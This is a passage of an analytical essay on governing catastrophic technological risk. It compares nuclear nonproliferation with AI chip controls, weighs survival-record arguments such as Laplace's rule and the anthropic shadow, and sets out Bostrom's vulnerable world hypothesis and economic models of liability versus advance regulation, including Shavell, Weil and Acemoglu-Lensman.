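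Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept part of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, since training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialized chips, which few countries can make. But they think the differences matter more. A nuclear power station can run without the steps unique to bomb-making, so inspectors can look for those steps. An AI system has no separate military mode, and one that helps chemists find new drugs may also help a terrorist design a nerve agent. Reactors and centrifuges are also hard to move unnoticed, whereas anyone can copy a model once its maker has released it.

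*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and that no input to it is as easy to withhold as enriched uranium. Smugglers have already taken advanced chips to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. The commentary also argues that even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's power, while the value of AI rises gradually, so there is no obvious threshold to defend. It concedes that superintelligence might create one.

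Kapoor and Narayanan add that rivals can match the leading models within months. If restrictions gain only that much time, they argue, governments should use it to build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. To gain more time, governments would have to restrict downloadable models and eventually the publication of research, and they would face the same demands again with the next digital technology. The history of encryption gives this argument some support.

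The critics oversimplify the nuclear case, however. Uranium ore is fairly common, but the ability to enrich it, a manufacturing skill like chipmaking, is scarce. That skill leaked too. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The line between civilian and military uranium is also less firm than Klyman and Piliero suggest, because most of the work of making bomb-grade uranium is done by the time it is fit for a reactor. Nuclear controls slowed the spread of weapons even though they leaked, so a leaky control on chips is not automatically worthless. But it would have to hold back far more copies of something much easier to copy.

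Hatz argues that much of the comparison's value does not depend on similarity, because a nuclear policy that would fail for AI is also a useful lesson. One such lesson comes from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 22 years later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. A country that leads in AI may find it equally hard to persuade its rivals that a limit is meant for everyone.

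Vermeer thinks nuclear-style controls could suit AI that poses serious and widely accepted dangers, needs great resources and depends on equipment that governments can monitor. But if people can build dangerous models on ordinary computers, he expects aggressive controls to fail as the encryption rules did, and he would instead rely on the kind of agreement among researchers that held after Asilomar. The dispute is therefore partly about how much specialized hardware the most dangerous systems will need, which can't be inferred from nuclear history.

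## What a record of survival can predict

People have been inventing dangerous things for hundreds of thousands of years, and humanity has survived. Gates relied on this record in 2023 when he argued that people could manage the risks of AI because they had managed such risks before. How well the record predicts the future depends on how many technologies it covers, how closely they resemble the next one, and whether anyone would have survived to observe a worse outcome.

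### Laplace's rule of succession

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how far a run of successes should reassure someone who knows nothing else about what produced it. Suppose that every trial has the same unknown chance of ending in disaster, and that before the first trial every value of that chance, from 0 to 100 percent, seems equally likely. After n trials without a disaster, the chance of a disaster on the next one is

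1/(n + 2).

The 2 comes from the starting assumption, which is equivalent to having already seen one disaster and one safe trial. If we count 20 powerful technologies since fire, none of which destroyed civilization, the estimated chance that the next one will destroy it is 1/22, or about 4.5 percent. If we count 100, the estimate is 1/102, or about 1 percent. It keeps falling slowly as the safe record grows, but never reaches zero.

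These numbers are poor estimates. With no trials at all, the rule gives a 50 percent chance of disaster, which would have been absurd for the first campfire. Someone who started as if they had already seen one disaster in 100 trials would put the risk at 1/200 after 100 safe inventions.

The choice of what to count is just as arbitrary. Patent offices have registered millions of inventions, and if each one counts, the risk from the next is negligible. But if only nuclear weapons and engineered germs are dangerous enough to count, n is 2 and the rule gives 25 percent. The rule assumes that the trials are alike, which is what people disagree about with AI, since some expect it to resemble the car and others the hydrogen bomb.

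Laplace used 5,000 years of sunrises to calculate odds of about 1.8 million to one in favor of the sun rising tomorrow. He added that the odds were far better for anyone who understood why it rises. Knowledge of how a technology works should likewise count for more than the number of earlier technologies, whether or not that knowledge is reassuring.

Survival is strong evidence when the trials are alike. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used it to estimate an upper limit on the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. If the risk of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. At an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly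 lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warn that no such guarantee exists for dangers our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear war. Applied to nuclear war, their method gives much weaker evidence of safety. Even with an annual risk of 1 in 35, there would have been about a one in ten chance of getting through the 81 years since the bombing of Nagasaki without a nuclear war. The record is therefore quite compatible with a risk of 1 in 50 a year, which would make a nuclear war more likely than not within 35 years.

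### Small risks that add up

If each invention carries the same independent risk p, the chance of surviving k of them is (1 − p)^k. At a risk of 1 percent per invention, the chance of survival falls below one half at the 69th invention and is about 37 percent after 100 (0.99^100). At 0.1 percent per invention, the chance of surviving all 100 is about 90 percent.

The 37 percent figure assumes that the risk is known to be exactly 1 percent. Under Laplace's assumptions, the risk is unknown, and each safe invention lowers the estimate. After 100 safe inventions, the chance of surviving another 100 is 101/201, or about 50 percent. This is higher than 37 percent because the true risk may be far below 1 percent, in which case survival is nearly certain, but it is still much lower than most people would guess.

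*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) argues that people exaggerate the value of reducing existential risks when they focus on the cumulative total instead of the risk in each period, and when they ignore the other risks that would remain. In the example above, making one of the 100 inventions perfectly safe raises the chance of surviving them all only from 36.6 percent to 37.0 percent, because the other 99 are as dangerous as before. Accumulated risk therefore supports institutions that make every invention a little safer, but it gives little reason to ban a particular invention unless that one is much more dangerous than the rest.

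### Inventions as balls in an urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy. They cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

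Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

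Szilard could have asked other physicists to keep quiet, but he would have had to explain why, which would have spread the secret. The US government could have closed the country's physics departments, but some of the expelled students would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the same method. Removing the ingredients would have meant confiscating the world's glass, metal or batteries. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people lose many cities and end up living without glass or electricity under constant police surveillance.

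Nuclear nonproliferation was possible because enriched uranium is a chokepoint, and as the thought experiment illustrates, no government created that chokepoint. The relative success of nuclear controls partly reflects diplomacy, but it also depended on a convenient fact of physics that may not hold for another technology.

Bostrom hypothesizes that, at some level of technology, the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve global problems that require cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 percent of the world's population or cuts world output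 by more than half for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

| Bostrom's type | How devastation comes about | His illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Easy nukes |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors gain strong reasons to use a destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that the victim can't answer |
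| Type 2b | Very many people profit from doing a little damage each | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| Type 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that responsible people miss | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into "strange matter" |

The more damage a weapon can do in a single use, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a germ that killed billions, one success anywhere would be enough to devastate civilization, which Bostrom expects would probably last only a few years.

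Penalties after harm would be useful mainly against the severe version of global warming. Dangerous emissions take time to build up, so governments could punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few cheats. But liability does not deter someone who is willing to die, or a state that answers to no court, and it has little effect on scientists who believe their experiment is safe. The urn is therefore a serious challenge to relying on outcome rules. It is almost as serious a challenge to bans, since every ban that Bostrom imagines for easy nukes either fails or comes close to dismantling modern life.

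### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that histories written by survivors make the worst disasters look rarer than they are, because nobody is left to record an extinction. In their example, an enormous volcanic eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period, and humanity would have a 10 percent chance of surviving it.

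Imagine 1,000 planets in this position. About 500 have no eruption. Of the 500 that do, 50 still have people afterwards. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50, or 1 in 11, have had an eruption. Inhabitants who took 1 in 11 as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates based on history. On this view, survival is weak evidence of safety, because survivors could not have observed anything else. Tegmark and Bostrom had made the same point about cosmic disasters in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, where they proposed an upper limit on the risk that does not rely on Earth's survival.

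Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks this is a mistake. He imagines a Martian who, in no danger herself, studies the history of Earth over many generations. She would reasonably infer from Earth's long survival that deadly eruptions are rare. A person on Earth who knows the same history has the same evidence, even though he could not have lived to see another outcome.

Thomas accepts the 1 in 11 figure but argues that a long survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and that this cancels the bias. If eruptions were as frequent and deadly as in the example, humanity would have a 55 percent chance of surviving each period and about a 1 in 400 chance of surviving ten. Someone who looks back on ten periods of survival therefore has good reason to doubt that eruptions are so common.

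Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested how far such a bias could distort their limits on natural extinction. In their simplest model, it changed the limits by less than a factor of two. If extinctions were frequent, most species that survived long enough to develop science would have developed it quickly, so their past would be short rather than 200,000 years long. The bias becomes severe only if science almost always takes a very long time to develop. If it always took about as long as the human past, the record would contain no information about the risk. They find that implausible because evolution and culture both involve a lot of chance.

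Thomas seems to have the better of the argument in the simple cases, but the dispute matters less for technology than for volcanoes. A disaster at Bostrom's threshold would leave up to 85 percent of humanity alive to record it, so its absence from the record is ordinary evidence. Even if Thomas is entirely right, he has shown only that we can learn from past survival as we learn a coin's odds from many tosses, and a new kind of technology may have different odds.

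### Near misses and smaller disasters

Events that people survived are more useful, because they leave witnesses and there are more of them. Similarly, nobody can learn from recent human history how often the very largest asteroid impacts happen, but astronomers can count smaller craters and search the sky for large objects that have not hit anything yet.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet naval officer, Vasili Arkhipov, reportedly refused to agree to fire a nuclear torpedo from a submarine that American ships were trying to force to the surface. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), Tegmark credits one man's courage with perhaps stopping a Soviet nuclear attack, and says humanity might deserve a B− for its management of such risks. President Kennedy later put the chance of the crisis ending in nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Bostrom cites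 an estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also notes that prominent scholars of international security, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the danger was always very low.

The number of incidents alone can't settle this disagreement, because the odds of escaping them all also depend on how likely each was to lead to war. If there were twelve incidents and each had a 5 percent chance of leading to war, the chance of escaping all twelve was 54 percent. If each had a 0.1 percent chance, it was 99 percent. Each incident's chance depends on what would have happened if it hadn't been stopped when it was, which investigators can partly find out. An incident that ended because one officer said no is much more alarming than one that ended at the second of five independent safeguards.

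Smaller disasters can also expose errors that a long run of luck would hide. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and other scientists on the bomb project correctly calculated that it would not. But in 1954, before the Castle Bravo test of a hydrogen bomb, American scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, or 8 at most, and got 15. They had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that this calculation was wrong rather than the one about the atmosphere. Someone who knew only that the atmosphere had never caught fire would have had little idea how fallible such calculations could be.

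### When the first mistake may be the last

People could learn from Castle Bravo because the world survived it. Tegmark's *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (2016) argues that people have usually learned to manage technology from their mistakes. They invented fire, then fire alarms and extinguishers. They invented cars, then driving schools, seat belts and airbags. Wisdom could lag behind power for a while because there was time to catch up. With nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and future strong AI, Tegmark wants people to get things right the first time, "because that might be the only time we'll have".

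The histories of fires, boilers and cars support the first half of this argument. The main safety rules came 36 to 110 years after the early disasters, and a great many people died because of the delays. But no boiler explosion could kill enough people to keep a society from passing a better law afterward, and trial and error works when each error is small compared with the society that has to learn from it.

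The second half holds only if the first failure big enough to make people act is also too big to recover from. That is a stronger assumption than that a technology can cause an enormous disaster. Many dangerous technologies fail on a small scale first. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, for example, was deadly but did not start a pandemic. With a germ that spreads easily from person to person, there might be no such warning. Whether AI systems would fail on a small scale first depends on what they can do.

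Warnings also help only if people act on them. Both superpowers knew throughout the Cold War that a nuclear war could destroy them, but Bostrom points out that decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He doubts that governments would do better with another danger if they had months instead of decades to negotiate.

Tegmark's argument is a good reason to make rules before harm occurs, but it does not show that those rules should ban capabilities. The boiler tests of 1852 and airliner certification apply before a particular machine has hurt anyone, and they leave people free to build it if it passes. Such tests would be enough for a technology whose dangers show up in testing, but they would be no use if the test itself were the danger, as Teller feared with the first atomic bomb.

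### The price of stopping every bad draw

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He says he has yet to see a data series showing that the damage small groups can do is growing, with guns, germs, computer hacking or anything else. He also worries that extreme cases make bad policy, as lawyers say they make bad law.

Some long-run evidence supports him. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen observes that violence between individuals has declined over the past four centuries, even as technology gave individuals more power. He suggests that better institutions and stronger norms increased what he calls the supply of safety faster than new inventions increased the danger. The fall in child mortality over the past two centuries is also consistent with societies getting better at protecting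 people. If this continues, the risk per invention in the past will overstate the risk in the future.

But Nielsen doubts that it will continue unaided, and a smooth trend would not reveal a sudden jump. William Leahy, an American admiral who had taught physics and chemistry, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Data on explosives up to 1944 would have supported him. Nielsen expects people to eventually discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage, and he expects superintelligence to make this happen sooner. He admits that this is largely intuition, though anyone who could prove it by describing such a recipe would have good reason to keep it secret.

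Because nobody knows what is in the urn, nobody can be confident that the next draw is safe, but it is also hard to justify very large sacrifices to avoid a black ball that may not exist.

The sacrifices could be very large. Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what reliable protection against individuals might require. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings and alerts officers, who can send police or a drone. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of its output.

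Mistakes would be a problem even if officials were honest. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world. A system that flagged only one innocent person in a thousand would flag 8 million innocent people, or a thousand for every plotter. Bostrom expects that in the easy-nukes world, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter after a few cities had been destroyed.

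Dishonest officials would be worse. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect a despot from revolt, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. An attempt to prevent every bad draw could therefore itself cause an irreversible catastrophe. A reader's comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of his hypothesis, points out that he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a technology appears with which a single malicious act could kill billions. Bostrom says he is offering one reason in favour of such powers, not a verdict on them, though critics often take him to be recommending the panopticon.

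He also suggests much milder measures, which would cover fewer dangers. Governments could require background checks for staff in certain biological laboratories. They could also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. These measures are more like licensing pilots than like a ban or a police state.

### Protective inventions first

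In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. It is an alternative both to banning a technology and to waiting for it to do harm. It could work even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because the order in which inventions arrive still matters.

Suppose that a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and an effective defence in 40, and that the risk of catastrophe in between is 1 percent a year. The chance of avoiding catastrophe during the 30-year gap is about 74 percent. If governments and researchers can delay the technology by 10 years, without giving it up permanently, and bring the defence forward by 10, the gap shrinks to 10 years and the chance rises to about 90 percent.

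The strategy makes no sense if the colour of each ball comes as a complete surprise, as it does with the original urn. Bostrom therefore suggests imagining that the balls also differ in texture, so that people can get some idea of a ball's colour before they pull it out. Nielsen departs further from the urn, because he thinks the danger of a discovery depends partly on when and where people make it. A germ that would devastate one population may be harmless in another that is already immune. Long-range missiles would have been less dangerous if an effective shield had existed before countries deployed them in large numbers.

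Some choices about which research to support look easy. Bostrom would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for making bombs easier to build. He would put more money into monitoring disease outbreaks, filtering air and detecting secret weapons programs. The biologists who warned against mirror bacteria made a similar distinction.

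Other choices are much harder because, as von Neumann said, no one can separate the lions from the lambs. Machines that make DNA help researchers develop vaccines but could also help them make germs. Even a weapon can be protective. Many nuclear strategists believe that missiles on submarines made the Cold War safer, because neither side could hope to destroy the other's submarines in a surprise attack, so neither had much reason to strike first. Someone sorting inventions into dangerous and protective ones in 1950 would probably have classed these missiles as dangerous and missed their protective effect.

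Better ordering also can't help much if no adequate defence is possible. Nielsen calls the worst discoveries of this kind "dominant" recipes for ruin, and thinks the only protection may be to keep people from developing the science that leads to them. That would be an unusually broad capability ban. He gives the examples of a cheap way to make a large black hole, which he finds implausible, and self-replicating machines, which he takes more seriously.

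Despite this, Nielsen calls himself an optimist. He compares people who deny the risks of superintelligence to a cancer patient who decides to "choose optimism" and carry on as before. For him, wise optimism begins with accepting that the risks are real. He proposes "coceleration", speeding up work on safety along with work on new capabilities. Safety here includes protections outside the technology itself, such as a population's immunity to a disease. The essay gives a direction more than a plan, and it provides no evidence that safety would keep up with capabilities.

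He is more convincing when he argues that markets will not supply some kinds of safety and may resist them. DuPont, for example, worked seriously on CFC substitutes only when it expected limits on CFCs.

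## Economic models of penalties after harm and limits in advance

The economic case for governing outcomes is that if a company must pay for all the harm it causes, it has a financial reason to prevent that harm, and the government doesn't need to tell it how. Economists have worked out when this argument holds and when a government should act before harm occurs. Their models are simple and some of the numbers in them are guesses, but we can use them to see which assumptions lead to which policy.

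### Shavell's four conditions

The standard analysis is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* by the economist Steven Shavell (1983), published in a law journal in 1984. It compares liability with safety rules that apply before any accident, and names four conditions that determine which is preferable.

| Condition | Liability works better if | Rules in advance work better if |
|---|---|---|
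| Knowledge | The people creating a risk understand it better than regulators do | Regulators understand it better |
| Ability to pay | The injurer can pay for the harm | The harm could exceed everything the injurer owns |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can identify the injurer and sue | The harm is widely spread, slow to appear or hard to trace |
| Running costs | Accidents are rare, so courts have little to do | Lawsuits would be frequent and expensive |

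The last condition usually favours liability, because a court acts only after an accident, while inspectors have to check everyone. Leaded petrol clearly fails the third condition.

A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), turns the first three conditions into mathematics. A firm spends x on safety, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident would do harm h, the best choice for society is the x that minimizes

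x + p(x) × h.

But the firm can't pay more than its assets, y, and victims sue only with probability q. A firm that cares only about money therefore minimizes

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Whenever q is below 1 or y is below h, the firm spends too little. A regulator has a different problem in this model. It doesn't know how much harm each firm could do, so it has to require the same spending from all of them, which is too much for the safest firms and too little for the most dangerous.

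In Shavell's numerical example, each firm could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If firms faced no liability, a regulator should require each to spend $86.12 on safety.

| Firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better policy if only one is available | Best required spending if both are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70.00 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76.00 |
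| $60,000 | 50% | Required spending | $86.12 |

In the top two rows, the best policy combines a low standard with liability. The standard forces the least careful firms to take some precautions, and the threat of a lawsuit makes more dangerous firms do more than the standard requires. In the bottom row, the threat is so weak that liability adds nothing. Liability alone is best only if every firm can pay in full and victims always sue.

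Shavell's usual answer is to combine penalties after harm with limits in advance, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants governments to rely on outcome rules alone. He thought the law roughly followed this pattern. The courts can deal with someone who cuts down a tree that hits a neighbour's garage, but nuclear plants and dangerous drugs also have regulators.

### A firm that cannot pay

Suppose that a firm with $100 billion in assets runs a project with a 0.1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is

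0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion.

The firm can lose only what it has, so its expected liability is

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million.

Now suppose that a safety measure costs $1 billion and would halve the risk. It would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but reduce the firm's expected liability by only $50 million, so a firm that looks only at its own costs won't buy it. A harsher liability law wouldn't change this, because a court could order the firm to pay $10 trillion but collect only $100 billion. If victims also had just an even chance of winning their case, the firm's expected liability without the measure would fall from $100 million to $50 million. If the disaster killed everyone, no one would be left to bring a case.

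The firm underspends on safety because the harm is large relative to its assets, whether or not the harm is reversible. A haulage company that can afford to pay damages for the deaths it causes has a good reason to maintain its brakes, even though death is irreversible.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, treats this gap as a realistic problem for firms as well as individuals. The legal scholar J. Mark Ramseyer argues that it helps explain the Fukushima disaster. In his view, Tokyo Electric built its reactors as it did because it would never have to pay the full cost of a meltdown. Japanese law didn't cap a nuclear operator's liability, but the company could pay no more than its assets were worth. Tokyo Electric may instead simply have underestimated the tsunami. In Shavell's model, the case for rules in advance gets stronger when firms underestimate a risk that the regulator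 understands.

The example leaves out some things a firm might care about. Its owners would lose future profits as well as present assets, and its managers might not want to cause a catastrophe even if it cost them nothing. But these concerns would have to be very strong to close a hundredfold gap.

### Weil's repair

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He still wants liability to be the main tool. A Harvard Law School announcement for a 2026 talk by Weil, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, lists the parts of his plan:

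- Strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if nobody can prove that it was careless.
- Compulsory insurance, with the required amount rising as a model's potentially dangerous capabilities increase.
- Punitive damages, which a court adds to ordinary compensation, to cover risks that nobody can insure.

Unusually, Weil would use punitive damages to charge a firm in advance for the risk of a catastrophe it couldn't pay for, when its AI causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse.

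In the example above, $9.9 billion of the expected harm is beyond the firm's ability to pay. Suppose the project also has a 10 percent chance of causing a minor accident that reveals the same danger. If the court then imposed punitive damages of $99 billion, the firm's expected payment would rise by 0.1 × $99 billion, or $9.9 billion, which would close the gap. If the chance of such an accident were only 1 percent, the damages would have to be $990 billion, more than the firm has. With these numbers, punitive damages close the gap only if revealing accidents are about a hundred times as likely as the catastrophe. For a technology that gives little warning, they provide only part of the missing incentive.

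Insurance could cover some of the rest. If the government required $1 trillion of cover and the insurer priced the risk correctly, the firm's expected cost would rise from $100 million to $1.1 billion. That is still only 11 percent of the expected harm, and the world's reinsurers, which insure insurers, together had less than $800 billion of capital in 2025. The insurer would also have to see how careful the firm was. If it charged careful and careless developers the same premium, insurance could make them less careful, because someone else would pay for their accidents. Shavell (2005) also analyses an alternative, requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets, which would leave dangerous work to firms with more to lose. For AI, that would favour the largest companies.

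Weil also acknowledges that firms might find it cheaper to eliminate the small accidents that trigger punitive damages than to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. People would then lose the warning that small accidents provide and remain in nearly as much danger. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. This test is sensible, but a court would have to apply it to a disaster that never happened, using expert estimates that could easily differ by a factor of 100.

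American courts would also need new powers. In his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says current law falls short partly because victims have to prove negligence. He says most objections come from people who doubt either that AI poses a catastrophic risk or that his plan is politically feasible.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung take the risk seriously but think liability should mainly fill gaps until regulators have proper rules. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. Shavell's results give some support to each side, because developers probably know more about their own models than regulators do but can't pay for the worst outcomes.

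Other supporters of liability want much smaller penalties. *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, published by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues that governments should punish harmful use and leave development alone. It points out that an audit, unlike a fraud prosecution, does nothing to a fraudster, and that start-ups can't afford the compliance work that large companies can. It would normally hold the user responsible for what an AI system produces on request, and suggests that lawmakers consider capping damages.

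The argument about fraud is good because fraud is common, traceable and covered by existing law. For catastrophes, a cap on liability makes the incentive worse. A $1 billion cap would reduce the example firm's expected liability from $100 million to $1 million. Weil and a16z both want to govern outcomes, but the payments they propose could differ by several orders of magnitude.

### When liability does better than a ban

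In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans compares liability with bans. In his model, scientists can improve either of two competing technologies, and people learn whether a technology is harmful only by using it. Once they know one is harmful, the government can ban its use, ban research on it, tax it or make its adopters liable. A ban on use always does better than a research ban but never better than a tax. Gans finds that in many scenarios liability works better than restrictions imposed in advance.

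Suppose the first version of a technology produces benefits of 10 and harm of 15, so people should not use it. An improved version, with benefits of 20 and the same harm, would be worth using. If the government bans research on the technology, nobody invents the improved version. Under liability, firms would have to pay for the harm, so they avoid the first version but still have a reason to develop the improved one.

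This is an advantage, and something like it happened with steamboats, whose high-pressure engines became much safer after Congress declined to ban them. But to focus on a particular case, Gans assumes that the harm is never larger than the benefit of the improved version. This excludes the $10 trillion disaster, for which no plausible improvement would compensate. His model also assumes that research is harmless until somebody uses the result, which would be wrong for mirror bacteria, because the experiment itself might start the epidemic.

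Gans also finds, as Shavell did, that liability gets weaker when firms can't pay for all the harm they cause. His result is therefore a good argument against banning technologies that do moderate harm, but it has little bearing on those that could cause catastrophes.

### Performance standards

A government can act before harm occurs by setting a standard for results and leaving the method to the firm. American crash-test rules work this way, as did the boiler pressure test of 1852. Economists tend to like these performance standards because firms can look for the cheapest way to meet them.

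In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese argues that the theoretical advantages of performance standards have made people too enthusiastic about them. A performance standard requires someone to measure the result, and a firm that is free to choose its method can choose one that improves the measurement but little else.

Volkswagen's diesel engines could not meet American limits on nitrogen oxides without losing performance. Resources' *Measuring Fuel Economy and Emissions* explains that the company therefore installed a device to get around the laboratory tests. Software turned the emission controls up when it detected a test and down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Regulators caught the company only after researchers drove the cars with measuring equipment on board. Coglianese concludes in *What Volkswagen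 Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that such regulation "only works when regulated firms' performance can be assured".

Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* describes an earlier case of the same trick. In 1998, the Environmental Protection Agency sued the leading makers of heavy diesel engines, whose engines had passed their tests but switched to a dirtier, more fuel-efficient setting during long stretches of highway driving. The manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, then a record for the agency. That penalty seems not to have been enough to deter Volkswagen, which later settled for $14.7 billion.

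The risk of a rare catastrophe is much harder to measure than emissions, which are easy to measure once someone looks in the right place. To confirm by trial alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a project had no more than a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster each time it ran, a regulator would need about 3,000 runs without a disaster (0.999^3,000 is about 5 percent). If the disaster is irreversible, the regulator can't accept even one during the test.

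Regulators therefore have to measure something else that predicts the disaster. This worked for boilers because a boiler that passes the pressure test will probably hold up in service. A standard is only as good as the test's ability to predict safety, and a firm that needs to pass has an incentive to find the cases where the prediction fails. Coglianese wants governments to plan how they will monitor compliance before they grant the flexibility of performance standards, and to examine the alternatives just as critically. He doesn't conclude that they should give up performance standards.

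### Adopting a dangerous technology slowly

Shavell's model takes the risk as given, but people often don't know how dangerous a new technology is and expect to learn more. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should adopt such a technology.

The model economy has many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an outcome called a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Damage grows in proportion to the technology's power. As long as no disaster happens, people gradually grow more confident that none will.

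In the simplest version, a sector should switch to the new technology once

N − O > μ × λ × η × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)].

Here N and O are what the sector would produce this year with the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are the rates at which they improve. The left side is this year's gain from switching. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster:

- μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all.
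- λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming.
- η is the probability that the sector could not switch back.
- d is the damage as a multiple of what the new technology produces.
- ρ is the discount rate, by which people value future output less than present output.

The bracketed term is the permanent loss a stuck sector would suffer, which equals the output of the old technology plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the output of the new one.

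Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 4 percent, and the probability of disaster starts at 20 percent. A disaster would arrive after 20 years on average and leave half of the adopting sectors unable to switch back to the old technology, with damage of one to five times their output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

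The last term of the formula explains why people should adopt a better technology more slowly overall. With growth of 2.6 percent, 1/(ρ − g_N) is about 71, and with growth of 3.8 percent it is 500, so a permanent loss that grows with the technology counts about seven times as much. The gain from switching also grows, but by much less. The first sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the more dangerous sectors should wait longer.

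The delay depends entirely on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back, η and the right side of the formula would be zero, and each sector should adopt the technology as soon as it was better than the old one. The paradox about growth also requires large damage. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

In this model, the delay is much shorter when people learn quickly. If a disaster would arrive after 2 years on average instead of 20, the slower technology could spread to every sector in about 12 years.

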